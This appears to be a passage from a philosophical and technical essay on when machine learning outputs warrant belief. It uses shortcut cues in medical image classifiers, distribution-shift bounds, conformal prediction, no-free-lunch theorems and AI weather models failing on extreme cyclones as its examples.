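The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged only 86% on the stricter measure. Much of the drop occurs because small error rates add up over 16 tries. The benchmark also overstates how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their trial models had got wrong. Individual human volunteers also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have got four such questions in a row right only 68% of the time.

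Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions that it got right only sometimes. The second kind is more directly relevant to luck, because a correct answer is unsafe if the model could easily have answered the same question wrongly on another run.

A consistent failure on one variant is harder to interpret. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three questions together. The correct answers to those three may have been unsafe, or the fourth question may have been harder for the models despite its similar wording. Which explanation is right depends on how similar a question must be for an error on it to count against the correct answers.

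Some of the mistakes look like shortcuts. In about 8% of the wrong answers, by an automated judge's estimate, a model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of accounting for a changed detail. A correct answer to the familiar version might therefore have come from memory. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers.

Passing a test like this rules out only the errors that the chosen variations could have exposed. If every variant of a mole photograph kept the ruler, the classifier could pass them all by relying on the ruler.

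### Remove the suspected cue

An assessor who suspects that the diagnosis depends on the ruler can edit the ruler out, or add one beside a harmless mole. If the diagnosis changes, the ruler affects it. Another approach is to keep the suspected shortcut and remove the evidence the system is supposed to use.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks for models that answer questions about pictures and videos. Without the images, four of the leading models at the time, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the public questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark. Answering held-out questions without the X-rays, it beat the leading image models they compared it with and scored over 10% higher than radiologists.

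The benchmark questions clearly gave away many of the answers. But a model that kept 70% of its score without the pictures may still have used them when it had them. GPT-5.1 did worse when told the image was missing and asked to guess, so even its behaviour without images depended on the instructions.

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) avoided some of this difficulty by swapping X-rays. They gave 2,548 yes-or-no questions to eight openly available systems, two of which received only text and served as controls. For questions about whether a finding was present, they replaced the X-ray first with one from another patient for whom the right answer was the same, and then with one from a patient for whom it was the opposite. A perfect system would keep all of its correct answers after the first swap and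 change all of them after the second.

Four systems used the image, but they changed only 48% to 60% of their correct answers when the right answer was reversed. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" regardless of the image. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15% of its correct answers when the right answer was reversed and 14% when it stayed the same, so its changes had little to do with the finding.

Accuracy alone did not show these differences. A text-only control scored 91.8% on a group of questions whose answer was always "yes". In a separate comparison on a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

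Swapping in an X-ray with the opposite answer is close to a direct test of Nozick's sensitivity condition, because it checks whether the system would still say "yes" if the finding were absent. But another patient's X-ray also differs in many other ways. Editing one image changes less but can introduce a new cue. An assessor can remove only the shortcuts that someone has thought of.

### Compare models with equal test scores

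Comparing several models can reveal that a test has missed something, even if nobody knows what. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out cases but behave differently elsewhere. They trained models that differed only in random choices, such as the starting weights, and found that models with nearly equal test scores could perform quite differently on further tests, including some with medical images.

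The X-ray networks show the same thing. The standard deviation of their AUC was at most 0.006 on held-out images from their own dataset, but 0.04 or 0.05 on the other dataset. DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that a published recipe can produce "a whole range of models" because training involves chance.

Suppose a hospital trains ten mole classifiers that all score 95%, and they disagree about a new patient. At least one must be wrong, and their scores give no reason to prefer any of them. Agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems, because all ten may have learned to detect the rulers that doctors often place beside suspicious moles in photos.

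Getting a good classifier from such a procedure involves luck, since another set of starting weights might have produced a bad one. Like the hospital's luck in having an excellent archive, this is luck in getting a good instrument, and it doesn't prevent knowledge or make the classifier's outputs right only by luck. If we hold the chosen classifier's weights fixed, its outputs may be perfectly safe. The chance in training is a reason to test each finished classifier separately.

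### Inspect the internal features

Researchers can also look inside a network for parts that respond to a shortcut. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) examined an image network's 144 attention heads, which are components that give different parts of an input different weights. On one X-ray, a single head put 34.6% of its attention on a patch of corner text, compared with about 0.5% under an even spread. The head favoured the corner over the lungs in 62% of 200 X-rays.

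To check whether text was responsible, they filled the corner with realistic-looking tissue. In the affected images, the head's attention to the lungs rose by 52% on average, while in the others it hardly changed. An earlier attempt with a plain grey patch had been misleading because the head attended to the patch itself.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi then disabled the head in a network that other developers had trained to diagnose chest X-rays. The diagnosis changed in 4.9% of the images in which the head favoured the corner and 5.2% of the others. Disabling two more heads raised the figures to 9.8% and 11.7%. They conclude that other parts of the network must carry the same information, and that testing outputs can't detect the shortcut.

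That may be so, but the results fit a simpler explanation at least as well, which is that the head responds to text but has little influence on the diagnosis. The researchers had identified the head in a network trained on ordinary images, which had never had to diagnose anything.

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that being able to identify the hospital from a network's internal features doesn't show that the network relies on that information. In one example from the review, researchers removed most of the hospital information from the features of a model for tissue images. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, but the AUC for identifying disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. This suggests that the model's diagnoses mostly didn't need the hospital information.

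Better tools try to measure influence directly. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) look for directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to visual concepts and calculate how much each would affect the output. They tested the method on models they had trained on artificial images with a known misleading feature. It correctly identified which way that feature shifted the output 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method that looked only at correlations between images and outputs. But it didn't work for features that concerned position in the image, such as left or right, and many shortcuts in chest X-rays involve position.

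Even real influence need not make an output unsafe. Vandenburgh imagines a model that must report whether $x$ is 0 or 1, but also receives an irrelevant number $y$, which is 0 or 1 as well. It calculates

$$z = x + 0.3xy$$

and reports 1 if $z$ is above 0.5. When $x$ is 1, $y$ affects the calculation, but it never changes the answer, which is always right. If an internal inspection turns up a suspicious feature, the assessor should therefore go back and vary that feature in the input.

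### Stable beliefs and faulty explanations

The tests so far concern one output at a time. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) measures how well a belief holds up alongside a model's other beliefs. A model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also find it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo would then be more fragile than its belief about Paris.

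They trained probes to estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true, false or neither. Let $X$ be the set of statements that it doesn't treat as false, and $t$ the lowest probability among those it treats as true. The stability of a belief $P$ is

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of other statements } x \text{ in } X \text{ with } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of other statements in } X}.$$

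If the probability of $P$ stays above the threshold given 88 of 100 other statements, the stability of $P$ is 0.88. The researchers estimated the conditional probabilities by applying a probe to sentences of the form "Given $x$, $P$".

One study tested 12 language models on the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. The typical model's average stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. The study then compared beliefs that had similar probabilities when assessed on their own, repeatedly challenging the models about them in conversation. The less stable beliefs shifted more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject.

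So stability seems to predict something that a belief's probability does not. But a stable belief isn't necessarily safe, because it can be false. The measure also depends on probes, which can respond to something that merely correlates with truth.

A system's explanation of why its answer is right can also be tested. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) compared what language models did with how they explained it in two tasks, compiler optimisation (making programs run better) and choosing the settings for training a network. An explanation counted as grounded if the cause it named matched measurable changes in the results.

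In the task where the models could observe less of what determined the outcome, they acted successfully 31 percentage points more often than they gave grounded explanations. In the other task, they acted successfully 30 points less often than they gave grounded explanations, because they often diagnosed a problem correctly but failed to fix it. The difference between the two tasks was 61 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 33 to 91. The explanations were coherent in both tasks, so readers could not detect the mismatch from their fluency. With only two tasks, it is hard to be sure that the 61-point difference was caused by what the models could observe.

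Chacón Sartori argues that an artificial system deserves credit for understanding only if a correct explanation is properly connected to what it does. That requirement seems too strong for warrant. Many people can recognise a friend's face but can't accurately explain how, and a reliabilist would still count their beliefs as warranted. When a model acts successfully but its explanation is faulty, the faulty explanation doesn't show whether the success came from a reliable ability, badly described, or from luck.

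An explanation that doesn't reflect the real basis for an output can still do harm. Suppose the mole classifier's software prints "irregular border" beside every diagnosis of melanoma, although the classifier is responding to rulers in the images. A dermatologist who checks the border and finds it irregular will feel reassured and have even less reason to look for the ruler.

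## Working out whether measured reliability holds in a new setting

Suppose a hospital abroad wants to use the mole classifier. Its makers have a good test result from their own clinics and have found no sign that it relies on rulers. The margin of error on that result comes from Hoeffding's inequality, but *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) notes that the inequality doesn't hold across settings. The hospital has thousands of photographs of its own patients' moles but no biopsy results for them yet, and its doctors want to know how often the classifier will be right there.

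### Three kinds of change

Let $x$ be a photograph and $y$ the right answer. We can describe a setting by how often each pair occurs, and split that probability in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y).$$

The new hospital may differ from the old clinics in any of the following:

- *The mix of inputs*, $P(x)$. The hospital may see more elderly patients, for instance. If any given photograph is still just as likely to show a melanoma, so that $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same, this is *covariate shift*.
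- *How common each answer is*, $P(y)$. Melanoma may be rarer there. If melanomas and harmless moles each look the same as before, so that $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same, this is *label shift*.
- *The relation between input and answer*, $P(y \mid x)$. The same input may now call for a different answer. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, mention that Covid-19 mutated so that many of its early symptoms no longer predicted it well. Using a system can also change its surroundings. Forecasts of an epidemic, for example, influence decisions about lockdowns, which alter the epidemic.

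These changes can overlap. Where melanoma is rarer, an ambiguous photograph is less likely to show one, so label shift usually changes $P(y \mid x)$ as well. Sometimes we also can't tell from the photographs alone which change has happened. If the hospital's photographs look more suspicious than the old ones, its patients may have more melanomas or more harmless moles that resemble melanomas.

### Predicting the new figures

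Suppose the classifier catches 90% of melanomas (its *sensitivity*) and clears 90% of harmless moles (its *specificity*). It is then right about 90% of patients, however many of them have melanoma. But the share of its "melanoma" outputs that are right depends on the proportion of patients who have the disease, $\pi$:

$$P(\text{melanoma} \mid \text{output "melanoma"}) = \frac{0.9\pi}{0.9\pi + 0.1(1-\pi)}.$$

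In a specialist clinic where half the patients have melanoma, 90% of the classifier's "melanoma" outputs are right. In a screening programme where 2% have it, only about 16% are right, while the share of "benign" outputs that are right rises from 90% to 99.8%. Under Goldman's rule for inference, a dermatologist who moves from the clinic to the programme is no longer justified in believing the "melanoma" outputs, even though the classifier and its overall accuracy are the same.

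We can predict this without biopsies by estimating $\pi$, the share of patients who have melanoma, from $q$, the share the classifier labels "melanoma". Since $q = 0.9\pi + 0.1(1-\pi)$, $\pi = (q - 0.1)/0.8$. If $q$ is 11.6%, for example, $\pi$ is 2%. But the calculation assumes that melanomas and harmless moles look the same as before. Suppose a new camera darkens every picture and lowers the specificity to 88.4%. The classifier would then label 11.6% of patients "melanoma" even if none of them had it, and all of those labels would be wrong.

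A change in the mix of inputs can affect overall accuracy too. Suppose the classifier makes mistakes on 2% of type A moles and 30% of type B moles.

| Type | Error rate | Share at the old clinics | Share at the new hospital | New share ÷ old share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 90% | 20% | 0.22 |
| B | 30% | 10% | 80% | 8 |
| Overall error | | 4.8% | 24.4% | |

An assessor can predict the 24.4% error rate from the old test by *reweighting* it, which means multiplying how much each test case counts by the ratio in the last column. Out of 1,000 old test cases, the classifier would get 18 of type A and 30 of type B wrong. After reweighting, these count as 18 × 0.22 + 30 × 8 = 244 mistakes in 1,000.

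The prediction is less precise than the original figure because it rests mostly on the 100 cases of type B. A version of Hoeffding's inequality for weighted cases gives a margin of 10.9 points, compared with 4.3 for the unweighted test. The prediction also assumes that the error rate within each type stays the same. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes a similar condition for training on reweighted data. The known guarantee assumes that the relation between input and answer is unchanged, and it depends on how much the two settings differ.

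Reweighting fails for a type that the old clinics never saw, because the ratio's denominator would be zero. If 10% of the new patients have type C moles, 20% have type A and 70% have type B, the known types contribute 21.4 points of error. Type C could add anything from 0 to 10 points, so the overall error is between 21.4% and 31.4%. That range might be good enough for a decision about the whole hospital, but a patient with a type C mole can't learn from it how reliable their own diagnosis is.

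Photographs don't come sorted into types, and almost every photograph differs from all the others, so an assessor needs another way to compare the two settings.

### A bound on the new error

One approach is to compare the settings only in ways that matter to the rules a system could have learned. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a class of rules $H$, such as all the networks of a certain shape. They prove that every rule $h$ in the class satisfies

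$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h) \leq \varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}d + \lambda,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in each setting, $d$ is a measure of how far apart their inputs are, and $\lambda$ is the error of the best joint rule.

The distance $d$ depends on how often pairs of rules disagree. If $h$ and $h'$ are any two rules in the class, then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}d = \max_{h,h'} \left| P_{\text{old}}(h \neq h') - P_{\text{new}}(h \neq h') \right|.$$

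(Strictly, the maximum is a supremum.) We can calculate this without knowing the right answers, because we can check whether the two rules disagree about a photograph without knowing what it shows.

The last term is the smallest combined error that any one rule achieves in the two settings:

$$\lambda = \min_{h^* \in H} \left[ \varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h^*) + \varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h^*) \right].$$

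If $\lambda$ is large, no rule in the class works well in both settings, and the old data are a poor guide to the correct answers in the new one.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the best joint rule. Whenever the classifier $h$ is wrong in the new setting, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree. They disagree at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ more often in the new setting than in the old one, where they disagree only if one of them is wrong. The classifier's error in the new setting is therefore at most $\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}d + \varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h) + \varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h^*)$.

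The classifier that responds to rulers shows how this can help. Suppose half the patients in each setting have melanoma. At the old clinics, rulers appear beside 98% of melanomas and 2% of harmless moles, while the new hospital never uses them. The rule "melanoma if there is a ruler" and the rule "always benign" disagree on half of the old photographs and none of the new ones, so $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ is at least 50 points. The ruler classifier had a 2% error at the old clinics, so the bound on its error at the new hospital is at least 52%. Its actual error there would be 50%, because it would call every mole benign. An assessor could have seen the danger without any biopsies from the new hospital.

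To estimate $d$, Ben-David and colleagues suggest training a program to tell which setting an input came from. If the best program of a suitable kind misclassifies a fraction $e$ of a set with equal numbers of old and new photographs, then $\tfrac{1}{2}d = 1 - 2e$. An error rate of 45% makes $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ 10 percentage points. If the program is never wrong, $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ is 100 points and the bound is useless. Finding the best program usually takes too much computation, and using a worse one gives too low a value for $d$, so the settings look more alike than they are.

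The bound is often too loose for modern networks. An estimate from $m$ unlabelled inputs per setting adds a correction of

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(2m) + \ln(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $v$ is the *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexible the class of rules is. Even with a million photographs from each setting, a class with a VC dimension of only 100 would add about 22 points, and large networks are far more flexible than that. Networks can also often identify the hospital from a medical image, which makes $d$ large even if the classifier ignores the differences they detect. A high bound therefore doesn't show that a classifier will do badly.

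A low bound also requires a small $\lambda$, which is harder to establish. One of the two terms in $\lambda$ is the best joint rule's error in the new setting, which nobody can measure without knowing the right answers there. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, adds that reweighting the old data to resemble the new can increase $\lambda$ by any amount, even as the measurable part of the bound improves.

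Stavropoulos also proves a tighter bound. If a developer picks a rule with the lowest training error, that error is one of the terms in the bound. The term disappears if the developer instead chooses a classifier that stays close to every rule $f$ in the class. Its rate of disagreement with $f$ on the new inputs must be at most $f$'s error rate on the old labelled data plus a small margin. This applies to the best joint rule too, so the classifier's error in the new setting is at most $\lambda$ plus the margin. An assessor can check the condition without the new answers, but the bound still contains $\lambda$.

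### Settings that look the same

A small $d$ and a small $\lambda$ are enough together, but neither is enough alone, even under covariate shift, where the relation between input and answer is unchanged. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) show that neither is enough alone by constructing, for any learning method without labels from the new setting, a case in which the method has at least a 50% chance of producing a classifier that is wrong at least half the time.

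A simple version of their construction uses numbers instead of photographs. At the old clinics, every mole is benign and scores an odd number of hundredths (0.01, 0.03 and so on up to 0.99). At the new hospital, every mole scores an even number of hundredths, from 0.02 to 1.00. Each available rule classifies moles as melanoma below some cut-off and benign above it. Such rules barely separate odd hundredths from even ones, so $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ is only 2 points. No score occurs in both places, so the assumption that the same score always gets the same answer holds automatically.

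The learner would see the same data whether the even scores were all benign or all melanomas. Whatever classifier it produces, the error rates on those scores in the two cases add up to 100%, so in one case the classifier is wrong about them at least half the time.

The example of odd and even hundredths is artificial, but photographs raise the same problem. If no new photograph exactly matches an old one, the data can't contradict the claim that identical photographs get identical answers. People who rely on covariate shift in practice usually also assume that *similar* photographs get the same answer, which is a much stronger claim.

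*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* also gives two examples, one where reweighting the training data helps greatly and one where it does great harm. Suppose scores at the old clinics are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and every mole is a melanoma except those between 0.7 and 0.9. The best cut-off for the old data is 0.7, with moles above it classified as benign, which is wrong only for moles above 0.9. At the new hospital, every score is above 0.9. A classifier trained on the old data without reweighting labels all the new patients' moles benign, while one trained on data reweighted to match the new scores labels them all melanomas. If the relation between score and diagnosis is unchanged, the reweighted classifier is always right and the other always wrong. If moles above 0.9 are benign at the new hospital, the reverse is true. The available data are the same in both cases, so they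 can't show which method to use.

Another popular approach is to train a network to ignore whatever distinguishes the two settings. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues show with a counterexample that this can fail even if the network also does well in the old setting. In the mole case, training might make the network represent the two sets of photographs similarly by matching the new hospital's melanomas with the old clinics' harmless moles. The measured distance would then be small, but the classifier would label those melanomas harmless.

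The problem may remain hard even under strong assumptions about how the settings are related. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner find that the amount of data required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, although most of it can be unlabelled data from the new setting.

### Accepting only some settings

A method can give better guarantees if it is allowed to refuse. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study methods that receive labelled cases from the old setting and unlabelled ones from the new. The method either rejects the new setting or accepts it and supplies a classifier. With high probability, it must meet two conditions:

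- If it accepts, the classifier has a low error rate in the new setting.
- If the inputs have the same distribution in both settings, it accepts.

The second condition prevents the method from avoiding mistakes by rejecting everything.

One kind of test looks for cases that the rules fitting the training data would classify differently. Suppose the right rule is a cut-off on a mole's width, and the training data show that the cut-off is between 5.9 and 6.1 millimetres. All the rules that fit would classify a mole 15 millimetres wide the same way, even if no mole in the training data was wider than 10. They differ only on moles within that narrow range, so the test can accept the new hospital if few of its patients have such moles. The classifier can therefore be reliable about moles unlike any in its training data, as long as the right rule is a cut-off and is the same in both places.

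Another test compares the *moments* of the old and new data. Moments are averages of the features and of their products, such as average width and the average of width times darkness. If these match closely enough, the method fits a polynomial to the old data and accepts. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. When the moments match closely, two polynomials that nearly agree across the old setting must therefore nearly agree across the new one.

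These tests assume nothing about the new inputs, but Klivans and colleagues prove that they work efficiently only when the rules are fairly simple and the training data has a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve. They also prove that, for some other classes of rules, any such method needs at least $2^{0.04n}$ samples when the number of features $n$ is large enough. At $n = 1{,}000$, that expression is about a trillion.

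The guarantee also depends on $\lambda$. Suppose the new hospital's photographs have exactly the same distribution as the old hospital's, but every correct diagnosis is reversed. The method must accept because the inputs match, and it will supply the same classifier as if the diagnoses had not changed. That classifier will be wrong about nearly every patient. Klivans and colleagues admit that this case is contrived, but it proves that no test of the inputs alone can remove the dependence on $\lambda$.

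Later work has extended these methods. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) covers neural networks and makes milder assumptions about the training data. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives methods that tolerate a stated amount of shift $\theta$. Their error can be as high as

$$\lambda + \text{opt} + 4\sqrt{\theta} + \epsilon,$$

where opt is the lowest training error that any rule in the class achieves and $\epsilon$ is a small margin. Tolerance is expensive. A $\theta$ of 1% adds 40 points to the guaranteed limit, and it takes a $\theta$ of 0.01% to bring that down to 4.

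Doctors might prefer a method that rejects individual patients instead of the whole hospital. In a model called PQ learning, the method must reject at most a small share $\epsilon$ of cases from the old setting, and it must accept and misclassify at most a share $\epsilon$ of *all* new cases. The error rate among the cases it accepts can therefore be much higher than $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 5% and the hospital has 1,000 patients, the method may accept and misclassify up to 50 of them. If it accepts only 100 patients, half of its diagnoses could be wrong.

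Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that rejecting whole settings and rejecting individual cases are equally hard computationally if nothing is assumed about the training data. They turn a method that rejects whole settings into one that rejects individual cases by using its rejections to separate regions of mostly new inputs from regions where it would accept. Known results about rejecting individual cases, called PQ learning, then imply that testing whole settings efficiently requires assumptions about the training data, even for simple rules. For rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a cut-off, the learner can do without those assumptions if it can ask for the right answers to cases of its own choosing before it sees the new setting.

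### Sets of answers

With *conformal prediction*, a system gives a set of answers instead of a single one, and the set is guaranteed to contain the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Developers can add the method to an existing classifier without knowing how the classifier works.

To set it up, they take, say, 99 labelled cases that the classifier hasn't trained on and give each a score, such as one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer. They then find the 90th lowest score. For each new patient, the set includes every answer whose score is no higher than that. If the new patient comes from the same distribution, the right answer's score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100 scores, so the set has a 90% chance of containing the right answer.

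The guarantee is an average over all patients, and a set can contain the right diagnosis without being informative. Suppose the system returns "melanoma or benign" for 800 patients out of 1,000 and a single answer for the other 200. It could be wrong about half of those 200 and still be right for 900 of the 1,000. A dermatologist who believed only the single answers would then be relying on a process that is right half the time.

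In a new setting, the guarantee weakens. *C-GRPO* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to the training of language models, proves that under covariate shift the probability of including the right answer is at least

$$1 - \delta - \varepsilon_{\text{shift}} - \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

Here $1-\delta$ is the intended probability, $n$ is the number of labelled cases used for setting up, and $\varepsilon_{\text{shift}}$ is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two settings give to the same event. With an intended 88%, a distance of 0.3 and 999 cases, only about 58% remains guaranteed. In an experiment, researchers set up their method on school mathematics problems and then tried it on other subjects. Even on difficult science questions, the answer sets contained the right answer well above the guaranteed rate. This is weaker evidence than it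 sounds, because the guaranteed rate is very low when the distance is large. The guarantee is also hard to apply because nobody can accurately estimate this distance from finite samples without further assumptions, as Ben-David and colleagues point out.

Reweighting can restore the original guarantee under covariate shift. According to *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), Tibshirani and colleagues proved this in 2019 for when the ratio between new and old input frequencies is known. In practice, developers usually have to estimate the ratio. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) covers settings that contain the same groups in different, unknown proportions. Its methods come with a guarantee and don't require anyone to describe the groups beforehand. They could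 suit a hospital that sees more type B moles, but not one that sees a type C absent from the labelled cases.

Other methods focus on the scores. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) bounds the loss by how far the distribution of scores moves, so a camera that altered every photograph but left the scores unchanged would do no harm. But the relevant score is the one for the right answer, which nobody at the new hospital knows yet. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) uses the classifier's own answers in place of the missing labels. Its guarantee also depends on the classifier's performance in the old setting and an assumed limit on the shift, so it avoids Roxanne's mistake of checking her fuel gauge only against itself. In experiments on standard sets of small images, the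 method reduced the loss but produced larger sets of answers.

### No free lunch

All these guarantees assume something about how new cases relate to old ones, and justifying such an assumption is an old problem. David Hume argued that logic can't show that the future will resemble the past, and that appealing to past success would be circular because it already assumes that resemblance. The *no-free-lunch theorems* of machine learning, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, are a related mathematical result.

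*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorems with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose someone has tasted six of them and must predict whether each of the other two is tasty. There are four possible outcomes. Any prediction is right about both bowls in one outcome, about one bowl in two outcomes, and about neither in one. Averaged over the four, every method of prediction is right half the time, including one that expects the opposite of whatever the first six bowls suggest.

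Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this average gives equal weight to every possible pattern of answers, which amounts to assuming that nobody can learn anything about unobserved cases. Wolpert gives no good reason to assume that. They accept the weaker conclusion that any method whose only input is data fails in some situation where another method succeeds. Every such method must therefore favour some patterns over others.

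They argue that many standard algorithms take a second input, a *model*, which is a set of candidate rules that the user chooses. One such algorithm picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on the training data. If there are $N$ rules and $n$ training cases, its expected error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2n}}$$

above that of the best rule in the set. With a million rules and 10,000 cases, that is 2.6 points. An algorithm that picked the rule with the *most* mistakes would get similarly close to the worst rule in the set. So there is a good reason to prefer the first algorithm, given the model, even though it will do badly if every rule in the model is bad. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) describes this as a model-relative justification and denies that any model has an absolute one.

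This is a good answer to the claim that all algorithms are equally justified, but it doesn't tell the hospital whether to trust the classifier. The 2.6 points apply only to new cases from the same distribution as the training data. Someone must also justify the choice of model, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that this leads back to Hume's problem. For deep networks it isn't clear what the model is, because developers don't choose it separately from the training method in the way the theory assumes.

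The philosopher Elliott Sober thinks Hume was wrong to move from "every inductive inference needs some assumption" to "there is one assumption that every inductive inference needs". The hospital needs a much narrower assumption than the uniformity of nature, such as that melanomas look the same in its patients as in earlier patients. Dermatologists may have good evidence for that from biopsies in many countries. That evidence rests on its own assumptions, so the regress continues, but at least the hospital isn't using the classifier's test result to justify relying on that result.

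### Warrant at the new hospital

For a reliabilist, the impossibility theorems concern what people can show, not which beliefs have warrant. Two hospitals could have identical photographs but reversed diagnoses, so that the same classifier is right 95% of the time at the first and 5% at the second. The doctors at both have the same evidence. On Goldman's theory, those at the first can be justified in believing the classifier, even though they can't rule out being at the second. This is much like the contrast between Norma in the park and Vicki in the vat.

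The safety condition makes the result depend on which changes could easily have happened. The possibility of a hospital where every diagnosis is reversed is enough to defeat a proof, but it is so remote that it probably doesn't prevent anyone from knowing that a patient has melanoma. A camera that darkens pictures is a much more serious threat, because hospitals often buy new cameras. So it may be most useful to ask what could easily have made $\lambda$ large, and dermatologists and technicians are better placed to answer that than statisticians.

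Plantinga requires an environment sufficiently like the one for which the faculties were designed, and the bound helps make this requirement more precise. A new setting can resemble the old one in its inputs, which $d$ measures, or in the answers that go with those inputs, which $\lambda$ measures. Plantinga's traveller near Alpha Centauri forms a false belief because the answer that goes with the trumpet sound has changed, and he could not discover this by listening more closely to the sound.

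If a test indicates that the new hospital's inputs differ from those used to measure the classifier's accuracy, doctors who know the result no longer have a reason to rely on the old accuracy figure. The classifier may still be reliable there, because the change could be harmless. But it seems reasonable for the doctors to stop believing its outputs until they have biopsy results.

Those results would make most of the theory unnecessary. With biopsies from 100 randomly chosen patients at the hospital, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 13.6 points without any assumption about how the hospital resembles the old clinics. The doctors could also have the classifier retrained on a mixture of old and new cases. Ben-David and colleagues show that if the new cases get a weight of $\alpha$, the weighted error differs from the error in the new setting by at most $(1-\alpha)(\tfrac{1}{2}d + \lambda)$.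 If $\tfrac{1}{2}d + \lambda$ is 30 points and $\alpha$ is 0.8, the difference is at most 6 points. But the retrained classifier would be a different process from the one the makers tested, so the hospital would need further biopsies to measure its reliability.

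## Testing systems outside their training conditions

Researchers in other fields have already run tests like the one the hospital needs. The most informative are those in which the researchers knew how the new conditions differed from the training data and could check the answers. Many of these tests come from weather forecasting, because every forecast can soon be compared with the actual weather.

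### Training without the strongest cyclones

An AI weather model takes the current state of the atmosphere and predicts its state a few hours later. To forecast further ahead, it uses its own prediction as the next input. Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether a model that had learned only from weaker cyclones could forecast stronger ones. They took an early AI weather model, FourCastNet, and prepared five sets of training data from 1979 to 2015:

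- the complete data,
- the data without any moment at which air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above,
- a set of the same reduced size that kept those cyclones and lost other weather at random,
- the data without strong cyclones in the western Pacific, and
- the data without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic.

They trained five networks on each set, from different starting weights, and tested them on Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. There were 20 of these, all with central pressures below 970 hectopascals. (The lower the pressure, the stronger the cyclone.)

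The networks trained without strong cyclones failed to forecast them. The pressures they forecast barely went below 980 hectopascals. If the forecast began when a cyclone was already stronger than any in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. Networks trained with other weather removed at random did about as well as those trained on the complete data, so the smaller amount of data wasn't the cause.

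Ordinary tests would have missed this failure, because the networks trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones. Nothing in a forecast indicated that it was wrong, so a forecaster would have expected a moderate storm when the real one was devastating. Whether such a network counts as reliable therefore depends on the range of cases used to evaluate it, since it was reliable over all weather but not over the strong cyclones that mattered most.

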